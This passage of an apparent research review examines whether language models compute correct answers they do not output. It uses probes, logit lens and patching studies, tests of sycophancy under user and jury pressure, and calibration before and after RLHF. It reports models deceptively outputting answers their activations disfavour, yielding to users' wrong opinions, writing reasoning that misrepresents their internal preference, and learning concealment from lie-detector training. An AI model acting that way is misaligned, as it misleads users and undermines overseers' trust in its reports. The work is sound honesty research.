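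Liu and colleagues studied two base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For each question, they compared the probability that a probe assigned to the correct answer with the probability that the model assigned to it when asked directly. They sorted the disagreements into three classes:

- **Confabulation:** either the model or the probe is uncertain, while the other strongly favours one answer.
- **Heterogeneity:** the model and the probe do well on different sets of questions.
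- **Deception:** the probe assigns a high probability to the correct answer, and the model assigns a high probability to a wrong one.

*Cognitive Dissonance* charts how common each class of disagreement was but doesn't give the shares as numbers. In a talk on the paper, Casper said that confabulation and heterogeneity explained much more of the disagreement than deception did. There was no notable cluster of questions on which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong.

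Casper gave the example of a model that answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and a probe that gets 75 per cent. The extra five points may not all be cases where the model computes the truth and outputs a falsehood, because Liu and colleagues found that much of a probe's advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers.

Suppose that on 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions, the model assigns "yes" a probability of 55 per cent when the correct answer is yes and 52 per cent when it is no. If half the correct answers are yes, the model answers yes to all ten and gets five right. A probe can learn to answer yes only when the model's probability is above about 53.5 per cent, which gets all ten right. This raises accuracy across the 100 questions by five percentage points, but the probe hasn't found any question on which the activations strongly favour an answer that the model didn't give.

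The comparison is also uneven, because the probe learns from many labelled examples while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues trained the model on examples from the same dataset, it beat the probe on two of three datasets. Combining the model's answers with the probe's could improve accuracy further, as we would expect if they make different mistakes.

GPT2-XL and GPT-J are small and old, so deception in this sense may be more common in later models. But even in those models, two high and opposed probabilities would not establish deliberate deception.

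### Choosing the correct answer from thirty attempts

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 of the model's answers to each question and selected the one with the highest probe score. Asked which town in south-east Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. Blaenavon, the correct answer, had the highest probe score.

The researchers tested two base models and the "Instruct" version of each, which its developer had trained further to follow instructions. The label doesn't indicate whether that training used human feedback, imitation or both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from greedy decoding, majority vote among the 30 samples, and selection by the probe. Winobias tests whether stereotypes about occupations affect how a model interprets pronouns.

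| Model | Trivia: greedy / vote / probe | Maths: greedy / vote / probe | Winobias: greedy / vote / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 63 / 65 / 62 | 25 / 49 / 60 | 69 / 62 / 83 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 66 / 68 / 68 | 30 / 62 / 70 | 73 / 66 / 84 |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 63 / 67 / 71 | 55 / 57 / 70 | 77 / 77 / 79 |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 69 / 71 / 73 | 89 / 91 / 91 | 75 / 76 / 83 |

Majority vote is the fairer comparison, since it also uses 30 samples but not the activations. In both base models, the probe did no better than the vote on trivia but much better on maths and Winobias. On those two tasks, then, the models had usable information about correctness that their most common answers did not reflect.

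The probe helped most on questions where the model had no clear preference for the correct answer. On some trivia questions, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave the same wrong answer in at least half of its samples but the correct one at least once. The probe chose the correct answer for 53 per cent of these questions, compared with 15 per cent for a random choice among the samples and 11 per cent for greedy decoding.

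### Knowledge as the ability to rank answers

A single reply is a poor measure of what a model knows, because a different wording or another sample may produce a different answer. Gekhman and colleagues therefore define knowledge by comparing answers. They take every pair of a correct answer a and a plausible wrong answer ã to a question q, and count how often a score S puts the correct one higher:

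$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

Ω is the set of pairs, and the term in the sum is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A model has perfect knowledge of the answer, relative to that score, when K is 1. An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score can also use its activations. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge when some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

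One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
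| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and the probe scores the correct candidate higher in all eight. This counts as perfect knowledge, which depends only on the order of the scores. But the probe gives "Volvo" only an 8 per cent chance of being correct, barely more than "BMW Group". Even the highest-scoring candidate gets less than 50 per cent, so a person who used the probe to judge each candidate separately, with that threshold, would reject all six.

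Ranking removes one of the problems Liu and colleagues identified. Moving the dividing line between yes and no doesn't change the order of the candidates, so it can't raise K. The comparison is still uneven, because the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and the external scores used none. Training the model on the same examples to judge candidates might narrow the gap.

#### The size of the gap

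Gekhman and colleagues tested three Instruct models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They don't say which of the models had undergone RLHF, and they tested no base models. The probe's average K was higher than that of the best external score for every model and every type of question. The relative gap was 57 per cent for Gemma 2 9B and 14 per cent for Llama 3 8B. It averaged 40 per cent over the three models, which implies about 49 per cent for Mistral 7B. (A gap of 40 per cent would mean, for instance, a K of 0.7 instead of 0.5.)

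In every case, the best external score came from asking the model whether a proposed answer was correct and measuring the probability of its verdict. Llama's gap was small because this method recovered most of what the probe could find. Asking a model to check an answer therefore reveals much of the information it doesn't use when generating one.

Using the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy to 23.7 per cent, from 21.2 per cent with greedy decoding. A wider gap in K did not always bring a larger gain. Gemma had the widest gap but gained only one point, while Llama had the narrowest and gained 3.3. K counts every pair, including those with a true answer that the researchers added by hand, but the probe can select only from answers the model generated.

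#### Known answers that never appeared

For 56 per cent of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the true answer to the candidates and scored them again. In 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had never generated it. The figure fell to 7.2 per cent when they counted only cases where no correct answer had appeared in any wording and the true answer had a probability below 1 per cent.

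An answer with a probability of 0.3 per cent would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95 per cent of the time, so the missing answers were probably even rarer. This rules out the explanation that the probe had merely learned which answers the model tends to generate, because it would then have ranked the missing answers near the bottom.

It is harder to rule out that the probe learned a slight preference for names in the dataset's standard form. The correct answers used for training matched the dataset's own wording, while the wrong ones were unusual samples from the model. Such a preference would also favour the true answers that the researchers added, so it could account for some of the 9 per cent, though many of the wrong candidates were ordinary names too.

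Gekhman and colleagues compare these cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when a person can't recall the word but would recognise it. The comparison suits their method, because they gave the model a candidate answer before the probe read its activations. The results are good evidence that the model processes correct and incorrect candidates differently, but they don't show that Gemma had computed "Volvo Buses" while it was generating "BMW".

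### Recall or truth?

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes mainly detect when a model is recalling stored associations, whether or not its answer is true. A model may wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago often appear together in its training data. That association is real and would correctly answer some other question about Obama, so the internal process may look much the same as when the model recalls a fact.

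To test this, they gave two base models 12,293 incomplete statements about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. They then blocked later positions in the text from attending to the person's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change for a wrong answer was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated". Otherwise they called it "unassociated", meaning that the model had relied little on the person named. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

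Probes separated unassociated errors from correct answers well and associated errors poorly:

| Model and method | AUC, unassociated errors | AUC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B, token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B, probe on the last token | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, token probability | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Some of this similarity follows from the definition, since an error counts as associated only if it depends on the name at least as much as a typical correct answer does. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this. They also corrupted the activations directly, at the name and at the last token, and again found that associated errors responded much like correct answers.

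Associated errors made up 16 per cent of Llama's errors overall, but about 29 per cent of its errors on the most popular people in the dataset. A probe tested mostly on obscure people could therefore seem more reliable than it would be on the questions users tend to ask.

This objection most weakens the claim that a model's activations contain a general signal of truth. Orgad and colleagues' AUC figures for detecting errors are open to it because they compare answers to different questions, so a probe could score well largely by detecting when the model has little information about the subject. Their probes also failed to transfer between tasks, which is further evidence against a general signal. However, Cheang and colleagues seem to have read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had generated an answer. Orgad and colleagues found a stronger signal on the answer itself,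 so a probe placed there might separate associated errors better.

This objection applies less to the ranking results. All the candidates for one question concern the same subject, so the model's familiarity with Volvo can't explain why the probe scores one manufacturer above another. The model could still associate some candidates with the subject more strongly than others. But if the probe followed those associations, we would expect it to give higher scores to the answers that the model usually generates, and in the Volvo example it did the opposite. Cheang and colleagues tested only one answer per question, so they didn't examine this possibility directly. Ranking rival answers to the questions that produced associated errors would be a good test.

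Even on associated errors, Llama's AUC of 0.69 is reliably above chance, while token probability does not help. Some information about correctness may remain when the model recalls a false association, but too little for a dependable detector. Developers could also train a model partly on a probe's classifications. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that this can lead to either honesty or concealment, depending on the conditions.

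### Gaps without RLHF

In the base versions of Mistral and Llama, the answers a probe could identify differed from the ones the models usually gave, and RLHF can't have caused this gap. Pretraining can produce such a gap by itself, because the most predictable continuation of a text is not always true. Orgad and colleagues suggest that mechanisms favouring likely text may override those favouring the truth.

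A model can also fail to output a correct answer that it is able to produce, because of the decoding method used to turn its probabilities into text. When Orgad and colleagues replaced greedy decoding with a vote among samples, maths accuracy rose from 25 to 49 per cent for base Mistral and from 30 to 62 per cent for base Llama, with no change to either model's parameters.

Finding a correct answer inside an RLHF-trained model that gives a wrong one does not show that RLHF created the gap. The same probe might have found the same gap in the base model. RLHF could still have widened it, but researchers would have to compare the model before and after RLHF to know.

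Orgad and colleagues' pairs of models offer only a rough comparison, because each model had its own set of persistent errors and the percentages therefore describe different questions. The gap between probe and output seemed to widen after further training on trivia questions, but not on Winobias. On trivia questions with a persistent wrong answer, the probe chose correctly 27 per cent of the time in base Mistral and 53 per cent in the Instruct version. For Llama, the figures were 35 and 43 per cent. On similar questions from Winobias, the figure for Mistral fell from 70 to 54 per cent, and Llama's barely changed.

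## Inside a model that gives the expected answer

The prompts in most of those probing experiments gave no hint of the answer the user expected. Researchers can run the same question with and without such a hint and look for the layer where the two runs diverge.

*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) uses an MMLU question that asks what, according to Kant, is the only thing that can be called good without qualification. The options are (A) right action, (B) good consequences, (C) happiness and (D) a good will. Given the question alone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answers D. When the prompt also contains arguments for A from three other AI models, it answers A. If the model still represents D as the answer somewhere in its 32 layers, its computed answer differs from its output, but if A has replaced D throughout, the model has computed the wrong answer.

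### The layers where the two runs diverge

Wang and colleagues applied milder pressure by putting a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before an MMLU question. The opinion was always wrong, and the model had to reply with a single letter. They looked inside two of their seven models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

At each layer, the logit lens gives a number for each of the four letters, written here as l. The researchers rescaled these numbers so that the leading option always scores 1 and the last always scores 0 (a tiny constant in the denominator is omitted):

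$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

Suppose the lens gives A, B, C and D the values 4, 2, 1 and 5. D then scores 1 and A scores 0.75. Values of 4.00, 3.98, 3.97 and 4.01 would produce the same scores, so the measure shows the order and relative spacing of the options, but not how strongly the model favours one of them.

In Llama's first ten layers, neither prompt produced a clear preference. The runs diverged between layers 16 and 19, as the user's option began to score highest in the run whose prompt included the user's opinion. In Qwen, this shift came at about layer 22. The correct option's score never became high in Llama's run with the opinion, which is the evidence that the model never formed the correct answer there.

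However, the curves appear to average over all questions, including those on which the model disagreed with the user. Llama agreed with the user on a little under half of the questions when the user also claimed some expertise. If the correct option rose and stayed high on half of the questions, but rose briefly and then collapsed on the rest, the average might also look like a preference that never became strong. Separate curves for the questions on which the model agreed with the user would show whether this happened.

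### Patching at the last layer

To test what causes sycophancy, Wang and colleagues copied activations between the plain run and the opinion run. They chose the layer where the logit lens's output probabilities differed most between the two prompts, which was layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen, though elsewhere they put Llama's peak at around layer 23. Copying Llama's activations from the plain run into the opinion run reduced sycophancy by 36 per cent, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47 per cent. They conclude that representations in the late layers cause sycophancy.

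This experiment confirms that the two runs end with different answers, but it doesn't locate the layer at which the opinion changed the answer. Layer 32 is Llama's last layer before the output layer, so copying its activations at the position of the answer amounts to copying the answer itself. The numbers fit this reading. The induced rate of 47 per cent is about the rate at which Llama agreed with users who claimed expertise, 46 to 49 per cent. If the reduction of 36 per cent means percentage points, about 11 per cent remained. A model that answers two thirds of plain questions correctly and spreads its errors evenly would pick any given wrong option that often when the prompt contains no opinion.

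### A jury of other models

Kumarappan and Mujoo applied stronger pressure to the same Llama model. They used 400 humanities questions on which the model gave the correct letter a probability above 80 per cent. For each question, they chose one wrong option and had three other models write short arguments for it. They then put the arguments of this "jury" into the prompt in several ways, including as text quoted by the user, as the model's own earlier replies and as the result of a software tool call.

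For comparison, a single user insisted on the wrong answer without giving any arguments. This was harsher than Wang and colleagues' prompt, because the user also named the correct letter and declared it wrong. The table gives some of the results:

| Source of pressure | Yield | Accuracy of the final-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Three anonymous viewpoints with weak arguments | 10.3% | 88.5% |
| One insistent user | 44.0% | 35.5% |
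| Three named models, quoted by the user | 75.8% | 18.8% |
| Three named models, presented as the model's own replies | 97.8% | 1.5% |
| Three named models with weak arguments, presented as a tool result | 99.8% | 0.5% |

Kumarappan and Mujoo describe yield as the rate at which the model flips from a correct to an incorrect answer, but they calculate it from activations. A question counts as a yield if the activations at layer 25 are closer to the average for the wrong letter than to the average for the correct one. The output also changed, with the probability of the correct letter falling by 0.764 on average when the user quoted the three named models.

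The last column comes from a probe that the researchers trained on plain prompts to identify the correct letter, then applied unchanged to prompts with pressure. If pressure had merely erased the answer, the probe would still have picked the correct one of the four letters on about 100 of the 400 questions. When the jury's text appeared as the model's own replies, the probe was right on only 6. A score so far below chance implies that the probe was consistently detecting a different letter. On the Kant question, it assigned A a probability of 81 per cent.

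Under the strongest pressure, the answer that the probe could read changed along with the output. On this measure, the model computed a wrong answer and reported it, so there was no gap between computation and output. The results for a single insistent user don't reveal many hidden correct answers either. The model resisted on 56 per cent of questions, but the probe found the correct letter on only 35.5 per cent. We would expect the probe to do better if many correct answers had survived behind wrong outputs.

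However, the researchers trained the probe only on questions that the model answered correctly, so the correct letter was also the letter the model was about to output. The probe may have learned to detect the upcoming letter rather than the correct one, especially at the final layer. If so, it would give the wrong letter when the model did, even if the model still represented the correct answer in some other form. Including questions that the model gets wrong without any pressure in the training set would help to separate the two.

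### Where the pressure takes effect

Kumarappan and Mujoo ran a patching experiment that is more informative than Wang and colleagues' because it covers many layers. They copied activations from the plain run into the run with the quoted jury, one layer at a time, and measured how much of its lost probability the correct letter recovered. Patching at layers 10 to 12 had no effect. Patching at layer 14 restored 38 per cent of the lost probability, at layer 16 about 87 per cent, and at layer 18 or later about 97 per cent.

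A patch at layer 10 fails because later layers can still attend to the jury's text and pick up its answer again. This process is almost complete by layer 18. Between these layers, the attention components accounted for the effect, while the feed-forward networks, the other main component of each layer, contributed nothing measurable. Mistral-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern at the same layers.

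These are also the layers in which the model normally forms its answer. On plain prompts, probes that read the activations at the start of the model's reply found the correct letter 41 per cent of the time at layer 14 and 80 per cent at layer 19. The jury therefore seems to have its effect while the model is forming its answer. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a strong preference for the correct option never emerged.

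Another experiment used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. The jury's arguments weakened some features and strengthened others. Resetting the weakened features to their normal values at layer 19 lowered the probability of the jury's answer by 15.6 percentage points, while resetting the strengthened ones lowered it by only 2.3. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that pressure mainly suppresses the model's ordinary reasoning rather than activating a dedicated mechanism for agreement.

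Resetting both sets lowered the probability of the jury's answer by 21.9 points, but the correct answer gained only 3.5. Most of the remaining probability went to the other two wrong options. If the correct answer had been intact at layer 19 and merely outweighed, we would expect it to have gained more. This test covered only 50 questions, and the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the activations changed the probabilities even before the researchers reset anything.

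The main results also depend on ending every prompt with "The correct answer is (", which forces the model to give a letter at once. When the user quoted a unanimous jury of four, yield was 80 per cent with this ending and 68 per cent without it. The second figure fell to 49 per cent when the researchers calibrated the measure on 2,000 questions instead of 400. With the recalibrated measure, yield was 38.5 per cent even when all four jurors argued for the correct answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo attribute this to differences between the added questions and the original ones, but the rates without the forced ending need an independent check.

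### When the model reasons first

A model that writes out its reasoning has more opportunity to notice that the user is wrong, but also more room to justify agreeing. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, compared immediate answers with answers after written reasoning in six models. The prompts included a tentative opinion, "I think the answer is [option], but I'm curious what you think." The table gives the share of questions on which each model adopted the user's wrong answer, counting only factual and mathematical questions that it answered correctly without the opinion:

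| Model | Immediate answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.5% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the rate doubled. A lower rate doesn't always mean the model went back to its original answer. Across all the questions, including matters of opinion, Llama switched to an option that was neither its own neutral answer nor the user's in 4 per cent of cases without reasoning and 31 per cent with it. Feng and colleagues see this as a sign of independent thinking, but it could also mean that the reasoning introduced new mistakes.

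To see when the preference changed, the researchers divided the written reasoning into ten equal parts and had the three open models answer after each one. They read the activations with a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, and compared the model's neutral answer with the answer it gave after the user stated an opinion. When reasoning led the model to agree with the user, its preference started at the neutral answer and moved towards the user's as the text progressed.

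The method largely fixes both ends of the curve, because Feng and colleagues grouped the cases by the model's answers with and without reasoning. With none of the reasoning in place, the prompt is almost the one they used for immediate answers, and with all of it, the model is about to give its final answer. The new information is that the preference changed over the course of the reasoning instead of at a single point.

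The text often didn't reflect this change. When the models' reasoning ended in the user's wrong answer on factual and mathematical questions, the most common fault was an abrupt switch, where the reasoning supported another answer, or none, until the conclusion adopted the user's. When the reasoning supported the correct answer, this is reasoning-answer decoupling without a deliberately flawed reward, but the category doesn't separate those cases from ones where the reasoning supported no answer. If the internal preference had already been moving towards the user's answer in the same cases, the written reasoning misrepresented it.

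Other faults in the reasoning hide sycophancy better. Some reasoning contained an invented fact or a calculation error that led to the user's answer. On opinion questions, the models mostly listed points in favour of the user's choice and left out the drawbacks. GPT-4o assigned the categories, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of three doctoral students on 200 samples. Even when reasoning led a model away from the user's answer, the text usually didn't mention the user's opinion.

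### Comparing base and post-trained models

Feng and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results can't show whether RLHF causes sycophancy. Kumarappan and Mujoo addressed this by comparing base and Instruct versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen under three kinds of jury pressure, using only questions that both versions answered confidently. Yield was at least as high in the base model as in the Instruct version in 10 of the 12 comparisons. For example, when the jury's text appeared as the model's own replies, yield was 92.0 per cent for base Qwen and 37.9 per cent for Instruct.

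This is strong evidence that a model doesn't need RLHF to adopt the answer of a unanimous jury. It also suggests that post-training as a whole can make a model more resistant. But the comparison didn't test the case that critics of RLHF have in mind, in which the model sees the opinion of one user. A jury supplies apparent evidence, since three sources that agree are often right. Replacing one of the three quoted jurors with one who argued for the correct answer reduced Llama's yield from 75.8 to 5.3 per cent. The model may be responding to unanimous testimony more than trying to please the user.

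OPT, Falcon and Pythia are the three models without an Instruct label among the seven that Wang and colleagues tested. Falcon agreed with a user's wrong answer about 90 per cent of the time when the user claimed some expertise. But these three models were weak at MMLU. Pythia was right on only about 17 per cent of questions even when the prompt attributed the wrong opinion to someone other than the user, so it may have computed few answers that a user's opinion could override.

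#### Political prompts

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared activations in the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B directly. She had earlier trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to distinguish Republicans from Democrats. The probe's weights define a direction ω in the model's activations at layer 18, and a text with activations h gets the score

$$s = h \cdot \omega$$

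with higher values for text that resembles Republican tweets. Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, most of them on politics, history or science. The base model often continued them as an advocate would. It completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." in the voice of the foundation, a conservative think tank, while the Instruct model described the organisation and listed its positions.

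The standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.235 in the base model to 0.07 in the Instruct model, about an elevenfold drop in variance. The Heritage Foundation prompt alone contributed more than a quarter of the base model's variance. Without it, the base model's standard deviation would still have been about 0.2, so the narrowing doesn't depend on one prompt.

Tam argues that RLHF leaves the partisan structure intact but cuts its connection to the output. She has good evidence that the direction exists in the Instruct model, where she trained the probe and it separated the two parties' tweets with an AUC of 0.935. Her evidence from the base model is less direct, because she didn't train a probe on that model and cautions against reading its scores as measures of partisanship. But pushing the base model's activations along a feature associated with attacks on President Biden led it to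 call federal diversity programmes "a joke". The same push left the Instruct model's description neutral. The feature therefore seems to carry political content in the base model and to influence the output much less after post-training.

Tam's claim that RLHF "severs" the connection is too strong, because in her earlier work, amplifying the whole partisan direction in the Instruct model reversed the stance of some of its replies. She also notes that the push changed the partisan score by the same amount in both models, but this follows from the formula, since adding a vector to h changes s by a fixed amount whatever the model does afterwards.

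The activations at layer 18 had changed as well. Tam identified five features with recognisable political content. Some were active on a few prompts in the base model, but none was active on any of the 84 prompts in the Instruct model. Post-training must therefore have altered the processing at or before layer 18, as well as the later steps that produce the text. A political stance has no correct answer for the model to conceal, so the study is better evidence that a direction can persist while the model uses it differently than that the model computes one answer and outputs another.

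#### Can RLHF be isolated?

Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF. Kumarappan and Mujoo define an Instruct model as one that has gone through an imitation stage followed by RLHF, and Tam also compares only the first and last versions. Imitation alone could teach a model to give balanced political answers if the examples were balanced. One stage might also increase agreement with users while another reduced it, and the final model would show only the combined result.

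Chat formatting may add another difference. If every prompt to Tam's Instruct model ended with the same marker for the start of a reply, the activations at that point might be more alike even if the way the model represents politics hadn't changed. Researchers could check this by giving both versions identical text. They could also separate the effects of the training stages by repeating the measurements on an open model such as Tülu 3 after each stage.

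### Override or replacement

The layer-by-layer studies disagree about what happens to the correct answer under pressure. They also differ in the kind of pressure and the place where the researchers looked:

| Study | Pressure | Where researchers read the answer | Correct answer under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | "Are you sure?", with no alternative | Single attention heads | Still readable in several heads |
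| Wang and colleagues | One opinion, before the question | Logit lens at the position of the answer | Never strongly favoured |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | A jury or an insistent user, after the question | Probe and logit lens at the position of the answer | Replaced by the suggested answer under strong pressure |
| Feng and colleagues | A tentative opinion, after the question | Tuned lens during written reasoning | Lost during the reasoning in some cases |

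The order of the prompt may explain part of the disagreement. In these models, the activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point. Kumarappan and Mujoo put the question and its options before the jury's arguments, so whatever the model computes while reading the Kant question is the same whether or not a jury follows. The arguments can change only later activations. "Replaced" therefore describes the position where the model gives its answer, not necessarily the whole network. Wang and colleagues put the opinion first, so it could affect how the model processed every option.

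The effect of pressure also depends on its content. An opinion or a jury gives the model a specific answer to put in place of the correct one, while "Are you sure?" does not. Small changes in wording also had large effects. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models agreed less when the prompt attributed the opinion to a third person, even an expert. Feng and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen, which gave up a correct answer 38 per cent of the time when the user tentatively offered a wrong opinion and 84 per cent of the time when "a Stanford professor" suggested the wrong option. Both groups tested the same 7-billion-parameter model, so the prompts or the choice of questions probably explain the difference.

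It may also matter whether the model recalls an answer or has to work it out. With Kumarappan and Mujoo's insistent user, the yield was 34 per cent on biology questions and 65.5 per cent on questions that required calculation. They suggest that the model can check a false claim more easily when it has stored the relevant fact. The wrong answer began to overtake the correct one at layer 16 on the calculation questions and at layer 27 on the humanities questions. A change as late as layer 27 could mean that the model had already recalled an answer, which the user's insistence then overrode. But this figure seems to be an average that includes questions on which the model resisted, and the main results list no clear onset for the insistent user.

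When a prompt suggests a wrong answer and the model has to reply at once, the evidence favours replacement at the position where the model answers. The evidence for override is stronger when a user objects without proposing an alternative, but it rests on probes of individual attention heads. To show that a correct answer survives and can still affect the output, researchers would need to find it on individual questions where the suggestion or objection led to a wrong answer, and then change the output by strengthening it.

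## Stated confidence compared with the model's own probabilities

A model can output the answer it computed but state a confidence that differs from the probability it assigned to that answer. Suppose an assistant replies, "The capital is Canberra, and I'm 95 per cent sure." The 95 per cent is its stated confidence, which raters can see and training can reward. The model may have given "Canberra" a token probability of only 70 per cent, which raters never see. The model's accuracy, meaning the share of answers of this kind that are right, may be 60 per cent.

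Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Researchers can check it for either the stated confidence or the token probability, and here both are higher than the accuracy. If we use token probability as the measure of what the model computed, the difference between 95 and 70 is also a gap between computation and output.

### Expected calibration error

Calibration describes many answers, not one. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

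$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Take ten answers in two bins:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. If the model had given every answer 60 per cent confidence, the ECE would be zero, because six of the ten are correct. But users could no longer tell from the confidence which answers to trust. This loss would lower AUC, the measure Orgad and colleagues used for their probes, from 0.71 to 0.5.

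*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) gives an example from practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were correct 93 per cent of the time, compared with only 55 per cent for answers to which GPT-3.5 assigned a similar probability.

### Before and after post-training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly before any RLHF. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the larger models' probabilities for the letters matched their accuracy well. The models could also judge their own answers. The researchers showed a model an answer it had generated, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability it assigned to "True". Answers that the largest model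 rated above 50 per cent were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general.

In a brief side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues looked at policies that had gone through RLHF. Their calibration appeared very poor, but a single temperature adjustment largely fixed it on three benchmarks. A temperature T changes each probability p to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

The researchers used T = 2.5, which turns probabilities of 97 and 3 per cent into 80 and 20. A temperature never changes the order of the options. RLHF seems to have exaggerated these models' preferences while preserving most of the information about their relative strength.

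Whether changing the temperature can repair the probabilities depends on the reward. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies each starting probability π₀ by exp(r/β). If the reward equals c ln π₀, so that answers the base model favours score higher, the result is proportional to π₀ raised to the power 1 + c/β, and a temperature of 1 + c/β restores the original probabilities exactly. But if a reward for agreeing with users makes a wrong answer more probable than the correct one, no temperature can reverse their order.

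The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The pretrained model's confidence generally matched its accuracy on part of MMLU, but post-training made the match significantly worse. The base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so a general loss of knowledge probably doesn't explain the change. The two calibration plots can't show whether the model lost information about its own uncertainty, because a curve can also move away from the ideal when the model exaggerates its confidence uniformly. The plots also don't isolate the effect of human feedback, because OpenAI used rewards from automatic classifiers as well.

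Exaggerated probabilities don't require biased raters. Suppose a model can't distinguish between questions where A is right, which make up 70 per cent, and questions where B is right. Pretraining charges the model −ln q when it gives probability q to what actually comes next, and the average charge is lowest if the model gives A a probability of 0.7. A task reward of 1 for each correct answer has the expected value

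$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

which is highest at q = 1. Even a flawless task reward therefore pushes the model to answer A every time, and its token probabilities stop expressing its uncertainty.

### When the words are better calibrated

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's token probabilities. They then asked several RLHF models to state a probability for their answers. Many commercial models don't reveal token probabilities, so the researchers estimated each model's own probabilities by sampling ten answers to each question and taking the share of the most common one.

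Each cell in the table gives the ECE of this sampled probability, then of the confidence the model stated for a single guess, then of the confidence it stated for the best of four guesses:

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
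| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

The models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their own probabilities, so some information about uncertainty had survived RLHF and appeared in the outputs. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which RLHF leaves good probabilities inside the model but trains it to give answers that don't reflect them.

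But the advantage is smaller than the table suggests. On science questions (SciQ), most of the improvement came from asking for four guesses, which probably lowers the model's confidence in each one. It did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5 scored 0.752 with sampled probabilities and 0.763 with four guesses on a measure of how accuracy improves as the least confident answers are dropped. The researchers also sampled Claude's answers with a setting that discards less probable tokens, which would make the model look more certain than its full probabilities imply.

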